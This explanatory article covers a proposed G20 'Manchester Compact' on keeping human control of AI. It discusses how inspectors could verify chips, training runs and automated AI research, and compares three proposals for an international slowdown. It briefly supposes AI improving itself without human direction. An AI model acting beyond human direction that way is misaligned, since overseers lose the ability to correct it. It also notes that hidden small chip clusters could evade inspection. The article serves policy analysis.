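On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four subjects for it: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

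The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block the compact's text. In September all its members, including China and Russia, backed a light-touch American framework for AI. Xi and Trump have each accepted some form of human control in principle, which makes that part of the compact the easiest to agree on and the least likely to change anything. Disclosure and independent checks would matter more, because they would let countries see whether a rival's developers were showing restraint.

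Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order risks leaving governments waiting for one another, as companies do. Parliament would not need other countries' consent to require Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, to accept independent checks.

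### What inspectors would have to check

A treaty that slowed AI development would need to cover chips, large training runs and automated research.

| Subject | How inspectors could check it | What they can check now |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Sales records, a register of owners, visits to data centres | The largest sites, from satellite images and power use, but not smuggled chips or small sites |
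| Large training runs | Logs of how the chips are working, with parts of the run repeated to confirm them | Whatever a cooperative developer shows them |
| Automated research | Records of AI agents' work, interviews, embedded evaluators | Whatever access a developer allows |

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to find because large clusters of them use so much electricity. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect.

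A training run is harder to identify, since the same chips can also run finished models for customers. Engineers have proposed devices that would record how much computing a chip did without revealing the model. This would reduce the fear of spying, which led Khrushchev to refuse nuclear inspectors. Governments would first have to trust the devices, and no such system yet works at the scale a treaty needs against a state determined to cheat.

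Automated research is the hardest to monitor. A thousand AI agents searching for better training methods may look from outside like a thousand agents writing ordinary software. What they discover might fit in a short document, which a developer could keep and use after the treaty ended. Only somebody with access to the work could tell the research from ordinary programming, so an agreement on automated research would need something like embedded evaluators in both Chinese and American companies.

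### Three ways to slow down together

The strictest recent proposal would halt progress first and loosen the restrictions later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. It would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer, because better methods would let developers do more within the same computing limit.

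Running at a typical 40% of their top speed, 16 hidden H100s would need about five years to reach the limit on training. A thousand would need about a month, so inspectors would have to find sites of that size quickly. The research ban gives inspectors no such margin, since a few people with notebooks could break it.

Its drafters acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist. The campaign group PauseAI, which also wants an international pause, argues that a treaty with strong enforcement "should be something that China will want to see as well". This is plausible if Chinese leaders share *Qiushi*'s fears, but that is the assumption that most needs proof. Amodei has called any halt infeasible and undesirable.

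Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed a conditional pause in *International agreements on AI safety*. Developers could continue working above a certain amount of computing power, but only with audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risk was unacceptable. Governments would commit to less at the start, so the agreement might be easier to sign, but it would postpone the hardest decision, which is whether to pause. Holden Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" where nobody can show convincingly that the risk is either high or low. This would be worse between rival states, because each would suspect the other's institute of finding danger only in foreign models.

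Under Amodei's plan, democracies would slow down without waiting for a treaty, but only as far as their lead over China allowed, while their governments tried to persuade China to join. This is the easiest of the three to begin, but the weakest if China refuses, because the slowdown ends when the lead does. The governments would also be asking China to negotiate while the chip controls tightened.

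The United States could make such a slowdown conditional and use it to test China's intentions. If American developers worked at half speed for two months, with outside evaluators confirming it, they would lose one month of a three-month lead. Washington could offer to continue if Beijing put its leading developers under the same limit and let inspectors verify compliance. If Beijing refused, American developers would return to full speed about two months ahead.
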